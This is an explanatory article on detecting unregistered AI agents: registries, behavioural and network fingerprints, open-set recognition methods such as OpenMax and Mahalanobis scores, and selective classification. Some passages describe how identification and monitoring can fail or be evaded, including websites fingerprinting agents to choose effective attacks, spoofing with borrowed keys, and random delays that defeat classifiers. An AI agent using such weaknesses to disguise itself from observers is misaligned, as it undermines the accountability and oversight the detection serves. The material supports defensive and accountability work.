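# Detecting outputs and actions of unregistered AI agents

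## Agents, registries and what it means to be unknown

Detecting unregistered AI agents means recognizing, from what an agent writes or does, that it is not on a given list. An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act. It can search a shop, answer a message, run a program or place an order, with little human direction between steps. People who run websites and marketplaces deal with these agents all the time and often don't know whose they are. Some keep and rely on a list of agents, called a registry. An agent is registered if it has an entry there and unregistered otherwise.

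*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems that arise when people cannot identify an AI system. A user cannot check whether the system holds a safety certificate, an investigator does not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody knows whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning agent. Some of the most closely related research on recognising agents starts from the opposite worry, that identifying an agent makes it easier to attack. In *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) and *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a website that works out which model drives a visiting agent in order to pick an attack that succeeds against that model. The technique for identifying an agent is much the same whether the aim is to attack it or to find out who is responsible for it.

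More than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to the company's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). The sample is large, because more than 20% of the web is behind that network (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). The automated share depends heavily on which requests are counted. Fortune (2026) reports Cloudflare's June figure as 57.5% of requests for web pages, while TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's public data to get 35.5% of all web requests for the third quarter. Agents acting on someone's behalf are a minority of this automation. In 2025 data from Human Security, which *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises, crawlers and scrapers made up nearly all AI-driven traffic, and agents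 carrying out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7%.

### Model, harness, operator, observer

A model alone turns an input into an output and stops. The harness is the software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, carrying out the actions specified in its output and feeding back the results. The AI company Anthropic defines "harness" in much this way and treats "scaffold" as a synonym. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the two, using "scaffolding" for the standing instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. An outside observer can rarely tell them apart, so "harness" can cover both.

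An agent told to buy a used laptop might run in a harness that opens a web page, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness performs the click and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the job is done or the harness stops it. Other harnesses skip the screenshot and give the model the page's HTML, or the tree of labelled buttons and fields that browsers build for screen readers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can pick a button at the bottom of the page, while one that reads the HTML may pick it straight away. So two agents that use the same model can behave quite differently on the same page.

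The operator is whoever runs the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes a finer distinction between developers, who build a system, deployers, who run it for others, and users, who give it instructions. A hobbyist with a home-made agent can be all three. The observer is whoever must judge the agent from outside, such as a website, a platform or another agent. The same paper notes that a deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, whereas an observer such as a service provider gets only those that concern its service.

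### What an observer can record

Some of that evidence is text, such as messages, reviews and answers to questions. Models differ in their habits as well as their abilities. When Yan and colleagues asked several models to choose a colour of the rainbow, twenty times each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red every time, and GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue every time. A pattern that tends to recur for one agent or model is a fingerprint. A colour preference is a weak fingerprint by itself, because the answer "blue" still leaves two candidates among those four, plus any number of untested models.

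A script on a web page can also log an agent's actions, including clicks, scrolls, keypresses and the pauses between them. These can reveal the harness as much as the model. Kang and colleagues built a page where a button appears only while the cursor hovers over a panel, to test whether an agent would find the button with the mouse or take it directly from the HTML. For a coding agent, the equivalent record is the sequence of files it edits and commands it runs, but an ordinary website can't log these, and collecting them requires direct access to the agent.

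The remaining kind of trace is network traffic. A program starts an encrypted connection by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, and these lists vary between pieces of software. Request headers and the timing of requests provide further clues. But these traces mostly reflect the networking software, which many applications share. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical network settings, and their mouse and keyboard behaviour distinguished them.

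An observer rarely has text, actions and traffic together. An online shop can log an agent's actions and traffic, but it gets text only if the agent fills in a form. An agent negotiating with another agent over a message channel may have only the other agent's text.

### One marketplace, four tasks

In a hypothetical marketplace for used electronics, sixteen registered agents, numbered 1 to 16, buy and sell for their users. Each registry entry is a product, meaning a model and harness under one name, with a named operator. The marketplace also holds labelled reference samples from all sixteen, which are recorded sessions known to have come from them. An agent is enrolled if the observer holds such samples for it. For now, the registered agents and the enrolled agents are the same sixteen, but the two groups will soon differ.

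When a new session begins, the marketplace could have any of four goals, and a method that is excellent for one can be useless for the others.

A detector may only need to tell agents from humans. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) traces the signal for this largely to the tool that drives the browser; the model contributes little. Detection still worked when agents replayed cursor movements recorded from real people, because the tool still triggered clicks through program calls. Such a detector flags both agent 3 and an unknown agent if they drive their browsers with the same tool, but it doesn't help identify them.

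A visitor may instead claim an identity, such as "I am agent 7". The marketplace then performs verification, which compares the session only with samples from agent 7 and returns a yes or a no. The claim may be no more than a name in a request, which any attacker can copy, as Chan and colleagues note in their ID proposal. A "no" doesn't establish who the visitor is, since it could be agent 8, an unregistered agent or a human.

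With no claim to test, the marketplace can look for the best match among the sixteen. If it assumes that one of them must be the source, it is doing closed-set identification, and it will identify an agent from outside the registry as whichever enrolled agent is nearest. High published accuracies often come from closed-set tests. Kang and colleagues reached 100% on six agents, human visitors and conventional crawlers, but their classifier would have assigned a seventh agent to one of those existing classes. *FP-Agent* (2026) evaluates its classifier on seven browsing agents and humans under the same assumption.

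Detecting unregistered agents calls for open-set identification, which adds "none of the enrolled agents" to the possible answers. Let $s(x,a)$ be the similarity between session $x$ and the reference samples of agent $a$, and let $t$ be a cut-off. The method finds the agent $a^*$ with the highest score. If $s(x,a^*) \geq t$, it returns $a^*$. Otherwise it returns "unknown", meaning that the session matches no enrolled agent well enough.

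Testing whether a classifier can detect unknown agents requires agents that are new to the classifier but whose identity the researchers know. Lugoloobi and colleagues used traces from fourteen models, training a classifier on thirteen and presenting the fourteenth as unknown, then repeating this with each model held out in turn. The design is sensible, but the unknown agents were fairly easy cases, which also limits what the results show about any marketplace. They ran in the same harness and on the same tasks as the other models, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

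### Scores, thresholds and errors

The results of the open-set rule depend heavily on the threshold $t$, as they do in Cloudflare's live bot detection system. Cloudflare assigns requests a bot score from 1 to 99. Clear-cut detections by fixed rules get a 1, and most scores from 2 to 99 come from machine learning. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* counts scores from 1 to 29 as bot traffic and scores of 30 or more as human. Traffic statistics built on these classes, such as the 35.5% above, therefore give the share of requests that scored below a chosen cutoff of 30, and a different cutoff would change that share.

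In a marketplace example with made-up numbers, ten sessions arrive whose sources are known. Five come from enrolled agents, with best-match scores of 92, 85, 78, 70 and 55 out of 100. The other five come from agents that are not enrolled, with scores of 74, 60, 48, 40 and 31.

With the threshold at 65, the enrolled session that scored 55 gets an unknown verdict, a false rejection rate of one in five. The outsider that scored 74 passes as one of the sixteen, so the false acceptance rate is also one in five. Raising the threshold to 75 eliminates the false acceptances but rejects two of the five enrolled sessions. Lowering it to 50 accepts every enrolled session, along with two outsiders. No threshold classifies all ten sessions correctly, because the two groups' scores overlap. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so separating the groups would take a better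 fingerprint.

AUROC, the usual summary of such a score, requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random enrolled sample scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. With five sessions on each side there are 25 pairs, and the enrolled session scores higher in all but three of them (70 is below 74, and 55 is below both 74 and 60). The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

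An AUROC below 0.5 can be a real result. It means that an unknown agent's sessions tend to look more like the enrolled agents than new sessions from the enrolled agents do. Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.38 for one model on a shopping task, and at that level the detector tends to label the wrong sessions unknown. They report a separate AUROC for each of the fourteen held-out models, and an average would have obscured this failure.

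AUROC also doesn't measure how often one enrolled agent is mistaken for another. If a session from agent 3 scores 90 but the system identifies it as agent 11, the marketplace bills the wrong operator, even though it hasn't rejected an enrolled agent or admitted an outsider.

### Four ways to be unknown

If a session falls below the threshold, the marketplace's verdict is "unknown". People use that word for at least four properties: absence from the registry, lack of enrolment, statistical unfamiliarity, and lack of a valid credential. A credential is a cryptographic proof, such as a signature, that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. Any one of these properties can occur without the other three, so an unknown verdict does not by itself show that the session came from an unregistered agent.

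An unregistered agent can still be identifiable. If an operator withdraws its agent from a marketplace after a dispute over fees, the entry disappears, but the old samples may still be on disk and the agent's signature may still verify against the operator's published key. If a new session closely matches those samples, a fingerprint detector is right to return a confident match. An agent may also be absent only because of the compiler's criteria. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) screened 95 candidates and documented 30 products, and an agent could be left out because too few people searched for it and its developer was small.

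An agent may be unknown only because it is not enrolled. Suppose a seventeenth agent joins the registry this morning with a valid key, but the marketplace has not yet collected labelled samples from it. It runs the same model in the same harness as agent 4, so its sessions resemble agent 4's and score far above the threshold. The detector returns "agent 4", which is by definition a false acceptance, even though the new agent is authorised to use the marketplace.

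A registered agent can still produce unfamiliar behavior. Agent 12 is registered, enrolled and signs its messages, but today it is negotiating in Portuguese and every reference sample is in English, so its score drops to 40. Changes in timing can also cause problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays between actions were enough to badly degrade the classifier until they retrained it on delayed traces.

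Agent 2 lacks a credential because its operator never set up signatures, but it is registered and enrolled, and it behaves as it always has. This was typical of web agents at the end of 2025. Among the thirty products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests in a way that a website could verify, so an observer who treated every unsigned visitor as unknown would recognize only one of the thirty. Seven published stable browser-identification strings and address ranges, while six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and home or local addresses. For twenty-one, the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

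A fingerprint measures only how familiar an agent's behavior is. The marketplace checks its own records to see whether an agent is registered or has samples on file, and it uses cryptography to verify a signature. To conclude that an unfamiliar agent is unregistered, the marketplace must also assume, for instance, that it has samples of every registered agent and that those samples cover how the agents behave today.

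### What exactly is on the list?

Registries can list different things, which complicates looking up a name. One might list models, down to the version. Another might list products, as the marketplace does, or operators, the companies and people responsible for what their agents do. A registry could also list running instances. In the ID proposal by Chan and colleagues, an instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction.

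Nobody has settled which unit is right. In its 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards agency NIST still asks how organisations might identify agents and what metadata is essential. Even listing products requires judgement. Staufer and colleagues combined a company's ready-made agent and its agent-building kit into one entry where the two served comparable uses, but separate entries would also have been reasonable.

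Six cases show how much rides on the unit. In each, "outsider" means someone with no entry of any kind in the registry.

| Case | List of models | List of products | List of operators | List of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 5's operator moves it to a new version of its model | No, until the version has an entry | Yes | Yes | Only if this session has an entry |
| An outsider fine-tunes a copy of agent 8's model and runs it | No, if a copy counts as a new model | No | No | No |
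| An outsider runs agent 5's listed model in another harness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent 10's operator starts routing steps to several models | Only if every model has an entry | Yes | Yes | Only if this session has an entry |
| An outsider's agent signs with agent 2's key | Depends on the outsider's model | No | No | No |
| An employee of agent 1's operator poses as agent 1 | No | No | Yes | No |

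The new version is probably the most common of these. Chan and colleagues would have the system's identifier change whenever the underlying model does. A registry of products does not require this, so agent 5 stays registered throughout. However, its reference samples now describe a model that has been replaced, which will probably cause a run of false rejections for an agent in good standing. Documentation lags in the same way. Chan and colleagues note in the same paper that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its risks.

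Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, can lead to the opposite error. Chan and colleagues give the fine-tuned copy its own identifier, linked to the original, because fine-tuning can change behaviour. But a light fine-tune may leave most habits intact, and if the outsider also copies the harness, the session may pass for one of agent 8's. If agent 8's own operator had done the fine-tuning, lists of products and operators would cover the copy without an update.

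If an outside agent runs agent 5's model in a different harness, a registry that lists models would count it as registered, but an observer may struggle to recognise the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on traces from one harness fell to near chance on traces from another, so samples of agent 5 are little use for recognising its model in other harnesses. An observer who wants to identify models would have to enrol each one using samples from several harnesses.

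A service that routes steps to several models, perhaps planning to an expensive one and clicking to a cheap one, has no single model to look up. If a registry lists models, such an agent can be registered at one step and unregistered at the next, within the same purchase. Even without routing, a product's name often doesn't identify its model, since nine of the thirty products in the index let users choose between providers. Chan and colleagues propose giving the composite a new ID linked to the IDs of its parts, but they concede that deployers would not notice a new system that a user creates by renting instances from them and combining the outputs at home.

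With the borrowed key, every cryptographic check succeeds. The signature proves that the sender holds agent 2's key, but nothing about the model, harness or person behind it. Chan and colleagues call it instance spoofing when an attacker uses someone else's ID for his own instances. They treat lending as a separate weakness, and suggest that owners may hesitate to lend because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. If the key is stolen, agent 2's operator takes the blame for what the thief does with it. A fingerprint can provide evidence of the theft that the credential can't, if the thief runs a different model or harness. If he runs the same product, his agent's text and actions may contain no sign of the theft.

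A person might pose as an agent, for example in a marketplace that charges agents lower fees. A verdict of "unknown" would be correct for such a session, since it matches no enrolled agent, but the conclusion "unregistered agent" would be false because there is no agent. The familiar tests are of little help because they were developed to catch software posing as people. A person can deliberately fail a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep software out. Human input is also not always a sign of fraud. Some of the browser agents in the index ask the user to approve steps such as logging in or paying, so a registered agent's session may well contain a few clicks by a person, usually at the moment of payment.

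## Open-set recognition: refusing to match the unfamiliar

To flag an outsider, the marketplace needs a score that drops when a session comes from none of the sixteen enrolled agents. It already has labelled samples, so the obvious move is to train an ordinary classifier on them. But an ordinary classifier has no way to answer "none of these". Its last layer computes one number per enrolled agent, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

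$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_a(x)}}{\sum_{b} e^{v_b(x)}}$$

Here $v_a(x)$ is the logit of agent $a$ for session $x$, and the sum runs over the enrolled agents only, so their probabilities add up to 1 for any session. If the session comes from a seventeenth agent, a person, or a broken script, the classifier still divides all the probability among the sixteen enrolled agents, often unevenly.

### Two agents and a nine-second pause

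Suppose the marketplace has enrolled just two agents and measures one thing, the average pause between clicks in a session. The fast agent's sessions average 1 second and the slow agent's average 3 seconds. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and both agents visit equally often. The log of the odds in favour of the slow agent is then

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{slow} \mid x)}{P(\text{fast} \mid x)} = \frac{(x-1)^2 - (x-3)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 8(x-2)$$

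At 2 seconds the odds are even. At 3 seconds, the slow agent's own average, they are about 3,000 to 1 in its favor. For a session with 9-second pauses the log odds are 56, or about $2 \times 10^{24}$ to 1. So the classifier assigns the slow agent a higher probability for this session than for a typical one, although 9 seconds is 12 standard deviations above the slow agent's average and the slow agent would essentially never produce such a session. The slow agent is by far the better guess if one of the two must be the source, but it is a mistake to assume that one of them must be.

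A distance rule drops that assumption. It might accept a session only if it falls within 3 standard deviations of some enrolled agent's average, which for the slow agent means between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds. The rule labels the 9-second session unknown and wrongly rejects only about 0.1% of the slow agent's own sessions.

If an unregistered agent's pauses also average 3 seconds, with the same spread, the classifier will label it as the slow agent and the distance rule will accept the match. No cut-off on pauses can fix this, because the two agents don't differ in their pauses. Some critics argue that this whole family of methods is aimed at the wrong problem.

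### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalised the 9-second problem. It starts from support vector machines, which in their simplest form separate two classes with a flat boundary and label everything on one side as the class of interest, however far it lies from any training sample. The two-agent classifier likewise labels everything above 2 seconds "slow agent", with no upper limit.

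They call the region far from all known samples open space. The open space risk of a method is the share of the territory it labels as a known class that lies in open space:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function $f(x)$ is 1 where the method recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space that the method labels as the class, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training samples, which keeps the integrals finite. For the slow agent, we take "far" to mean more than 3 standard deviations from its average, and we consider pauses of up to a minute. The classifier labels everything from 2 to 60 seconds as the slow agent, and 55.5 of those 58 seconds are open space, so its open space risk is about 0.96. The distance rule labels none of the open space as the slow agent, so its risk is 0.

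It is easy to get the risk down to nothing by recognising almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open set recognition as minimising a sum,

$$\arg\min_f \; \{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \}$$

where $R_E$ is the ordinary error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts. If the marketplace tightened its distance rule from 3 standard deviations to 1, it would enclose much less territory but reject nearly a third of each enrolled agent's own sessions. Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first. For the slow agent this would amount to an upper limit on the pause. With many features it leaves a slab, which is still endless in the other directions.

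Open space risk measures how much space a rule accepts far from the training data, but doesn't estimate how many unknowns appear in any region. Scheirer and colleagues had no basis for such an estimate, so they treat all labels as equally likely far from the data. That is reasonable for photographs of arbitrary objects, but less so for agents. Many agents run on the same few models and browser tools, so unregistered ones probably lie close to the enrolled ones in feature space, and a rule with an open space risk of 0 would accept nearly every session from the unregistered agent with 3-second pauses.

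### Thresholds on the classifier's own output

The simplest rule leaves the classifier unchanged and returns "unknown" if its highest probability falls below a cut-off. In the pause example, a cut-off of 0.9 rejects sessions between about 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, where the two agents are hard to tell apart, and accepts everything else, including the 9-second session. The rule therefore detects uncertainty between enrolled agents. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) likewise describes it as rejecting uncertain predictions, not unknown classes.

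The same thing happens in real networks. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and then gave it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. It assigned most of them to some digit with high probability. At a cut-off strict enough to let through only 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network correctly identified 8% of the digits. A looser cut-off that let through 10% raised that to 90%. This is an extreme case, because the network reduced each image to two numbers so that the researchers could plot them.

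A simple variation is to put the threshold on the highest logit instead. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 4, −4 and −5, with more than 99.9% for the top class, even though the highest logit is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second. This difference helps because networks tend to respond weakly to things they weren't trained on. In the digit experiment, the feature vector used to compute the logits had an average magnitude of 95 for digits and 32 for unknown characters.

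But unfamiliar inputs don't always produce weak responses. In the standard linear form of the two-agent classifier, the slow agent's logit keeps rising as the pauses get longer, so a threshold on that logit would accept the 9-second session too.

### Mahalanobis distance

Counting standard deviations is enough to measure how unusual a session is on one feature, but with several features, Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose an agent's pauses and scroll times usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A session one standard deviation slow on both is ordinary, while one that is equally slow on pauses but equally fast on scrolls is odd. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.0 for the ordinary session and 4.5 for the odd one.

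Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply this to the internal features of a trained network. They run the training samples through it, record the feature vector $f(x)$ just before the logits, and compute an average $\hat\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, for the spread around those averages. A new input gets the score

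$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)$$

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class. For the 9-second session it would be −144.

One test of the Mahalanobis score used a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the unknowns. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of the known images, the top-probability rule rejected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. Two refinements raised the latter to 96%: a small change to each input that increases its score, and a weighted combination of distances from several layers of the network. However, these unknowns were easy to reject because house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles.

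The method is useful for a registry because it can add a new class without retraining. Lee and colleagues do this by computing the class's average and updating the covariance. The marketplace could enrol its seventeenth agent this way, provided that the features learned from the first sixteen also distinguish the new one.

Text classifiers use similar rules. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) describes a standard baseline that converts a text into a vector, compares its direction with each known class's typical vector and rejects the text if the best similarity is too low. One of the paper's tasks is identifying authors, and it notes that a known author's text can land far from that author's average just because the topic changed. The same problem arose with Agent 12 when it started negotiating in Portuguese.

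### OpenMax

A single distance cut-off for all agents works poorly if some vary much more than others. OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method, models how far is too far separately for each class and builds the result into the class probabilities. It uses all the logits because the pattern across classes is informative. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs.

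1. For each class, average the logit lists of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their experiments). This curve comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. It suits the job because only the outermost examples bear on where a class ends.
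3. For a new input, take the classes with the highest logits and look up its distance from each average on that class's curve. The result, $w_j$, is near 0 for a typical member of class $j$ and near 1 for an outlier. OpenMax scales it down for lower-ranked classes.
4. Move that share of each logit to an extra class, "unknown": $\hat v_j = v_j(1-w_j)$ and $\hat v_0 = \sum_j v_j w_j$.
5. Apply softmax to the longer list. Reject the input if "unknown" comes out on top, or if the winning probability is below a cut-off.

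Plain softmax gives the same probabilities to any two inputs with logits of 10, 2 and 1, but correcting the first logit can separate them. If $w_1$ is 0.3 for one input, its top logit falls to 7 and "unknown" gets a logit of 3. The top class then has a probability of 0.97, so the input is accepted. If $w_1$ is 0.9 for the other, its top logit falls to 1 and "unknown" gets 9, which makes "unknown" by far the most probable class.

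Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding the probability of "unknown" controls open space risk, measured in logit space. They tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, 50,000 of them from the network's 1,000 known categories. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or about 4% of the total. Half of the 30,000 unknowns were "fooling images", synthetic patterns that other researchers had optimised to get a high probability for one class. These patterns rarely reproduce that class's usual logits for the other classes, so OpenMax is very well suited to rejecting them. Ordinary unknowns can be harder to reject, and Bendale and Boult concede that an unfamiliar kind of shark may produce logits too close to a known shark's for OpenMax to detect it.

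### What AUROC leaves out

Unlike AUROC, the open-set classification rate curve (OSCR) that Dhamija and colleagues proposed counts mix-ups between enrolled agents as errors. For every threshold $\theta$ it plots two rates against each other:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{enrolled samples given the right name with a score above } \theta}{\text{all enrolled samples}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown samples given any name with a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all unknown samples}}$$

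CCR is the correct classification rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the false acceptance rate under another name.

In the earlier example of ten marketplace sessions, the five enrolled ones scored 92, 85, 78, 70 and 55. If the system gives the session that scored 85 the wrong name, the AUROC is still 0.88 because the scores haven't changed. On the OSCR curve, however, the correct classification rate at a threshold of 75 falls from three in five to two in five, and no threshold can raise it above four in five.

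AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, while an operator has to pick one, usually at a low false acceptance rate. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, show how much this can matter. In their easiest test the known classes were dog breeds and the unknowns were things like vehicles and food. With the same kind of ordinary training, maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.97 and OpenMax 0.92, but the ranking at a fixed false acceptance rate was often the reverse:

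| Unknown images accepted | Dogs correctly named, maximum logit | Dogs correctly named, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 28% |
| 1% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 66% | 62% |

A site that can tolerate one false acceptance in a thousand should prefer OpenMax here, even though maximum logit has the higher AUROC. The comparison slightly favors OpenMax, because Bisgin and colleagues tuned its settings on pictures of other four-legged animals, while maximum logit has no settings to tune.

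In the hardest test, where the unknowns resembled the known classes, no method clearly beat the simple threshold on the top probability, which itself performed poorly. With ordinary training, no cut-off could bring the threshold's false acceptance rate down to 1%, a failure that occurs when many scores round to exactly 1.

### Do better classifiers reject better?

By 2021 researchers had published many specialised open-set methods and reported that most of them beat the top-probability rule by a wide margin. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that much of the gain came from better training in general. They trained three methods on the standard small image benchmarks, holding out some classes as unknowns, and found a correlation of 0.95 between each model's accuracy on the known classes and its AUROC for detecting the unknown ones.

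They then tested ready-made models of several designs, which already recognised the 1,000 standard categories of ImageNet, a large photo collection, on two sets of 1,000 further categories. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family of models, it was 0.99 or higher on both sets. One model, a vision transformer, did not fit the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" categories.

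A correlation alone wouldn't show that improving a classifier makes it better at rejection, so they tested this by improving the plain baseline. They used longer training, more varied images and label smoothing, which sets the training target for the right class slightly below certainty. On the hardest of the small benchmarks, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the baseline's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.83. The best specialised method, given similar improvements, also reached 0.83. The two scored almost the same on average across the six benchmarks.

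They also found that on ImageNet, replacing unknown categories that differ greatly from the known ones with similar ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown categories lowered it by only about 0.6. If this carries over to agents, one unregistered agent that closely resembles agent 4 is a bigger problem for a marketplace than many that resemble no registered agent.

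Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A well-trained classifier tends to have low confidence where it is likely to be wrong, so low confidence can serve as a sign of an unknown. This explanation works only for unknowns that resemble the ambiguous cases among the known classes. The two-agent classifier is perfectly calibrated on the enrolled agents and names them correctly 98% of the time, the best any classifier can do from pauses alone, yet it still accepts the 9-second session.

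Later experiments show that a change in training can improve or worsen rejection of unknown classes while barely affecting accuracy on known ones. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (Rabin, Davis and colleagues, 2024) scored images by their distance from the nearest class average and varied the training. On small photographs of 100 known classes, label smoothing raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.68, while accuracy went from 62.7% to 62.1%. On photographs of aircraft, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 0.65 to 0.57, and accuracy again barely moved. Among browsing agents, too, the easiest one to identify was among the hardest to flag as unknown.

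*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains that Vaze and colleagues found to how good training arranges a network's features. Such training packs each known class tightly and keeps the classes apart, which leaves more of the space free for unknowns. This applies the older concern with open space to the network's internal features. The paper's method smooths the labels of clear examples more than those of borderline ones, and on fine-grained images it improved AUROC, OSCR and ordinary accuracy by up to 4.7%. This explanation fits the evidence better than accuracy alone, since training can tighten the classes without changing which class the network predicts.

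Almost all of this evidence comes from images. Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to sort abstracts of research papers into 132 subject areas, with another 44 held back as unknowns. A method that had worked well on images did not significantly outperform the top probability or the maximum logit. The best area under the OSCR curve was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. In a preliminary run with only eight subjects, BERT reached 0.68. Both models are old and weak, and they may have sorted even the known subjects poorly. The area under the curve can't show whether they did, because it drops both when a model misclassifies a known subject and when it accepts an unknown one.

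## Selective classification: abstaining when unsure

A classifier that mixes up known classes can avoid some of those mistakes by abstaining when it is unsure. This is called selective classification, or classification with a reject option, and it is decades older than open-set recognition. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier $f$, which picks a name for session $x$, with a selection function $g$. The system gives the name if $g(x)=1$ and abstains if $g(x)=0$.

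### Chow's rule

Suppose the marketplace loses 10 dollars each time it bills the wrong operator, and pays 1 dollar each time a member of staff checks a session by hand. Assume for now that every session comes from an enrolled agent. If the classifier's highest probability for a session is $p$, using the name costs $10(1-p)$ dollars on average, while abstaining costs 1 dollar. Abstaining is cheaper whenever $p$ is below 0.9. With a cost $c_e$ for an error and $c_a$ for abstaining, the rule is

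$$\text{abstain if} \quad 1-\max_a P(a \mid x) > \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It still applies a threshold to the top probability, but the costs now determine that threshold. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower average cost, because this one chooses the option with the lower expected cost for every session.

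Without abstention, the classifier in the two-agent pause example would misname about 228 of every 10,000 sessions, costing $2,280. With Chow's rule, it would misname 54 and send 680 to staff, for a total cost of $1,220.

Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A marketplace might need separate thresholds if its classifier were overconfident about agent 3 but not about agent 11.

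### Risk, coverage and guarantees

Two numbers describe a selective classifier. Coverage is the share of sessions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $y$ is the true source, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. For the two agents, the risk is 2.3% at full coverage, 0.6% at 93% coverage (cut-off 0.9) and 0.1% at 80% coverage (cut-off 0.99).

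An operator who can't quantify how bad errors are can instead set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three versions of the problem have the same kind of solution, which is to choose the best name and abstain when its expected loss is above a threshold.

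El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, show that a selective classifier can be guaranteed never to be wrong if at least one of the candidate rules makes no errors. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of these rules agree. Suppose the two agents' pauses never overlapped, and the pauses in the training sessions ran up to 1.8 seconds for the fast agent and from 2.4 seconds for the slow one. Any cut-off between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds fits, so the strategy abstains in that gap and never confuses the two agents outside it. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training samples. With infinitely many rules there is no such guarantee in general, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with linear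 classifiers where avoiding all errors means abstaining on every input.

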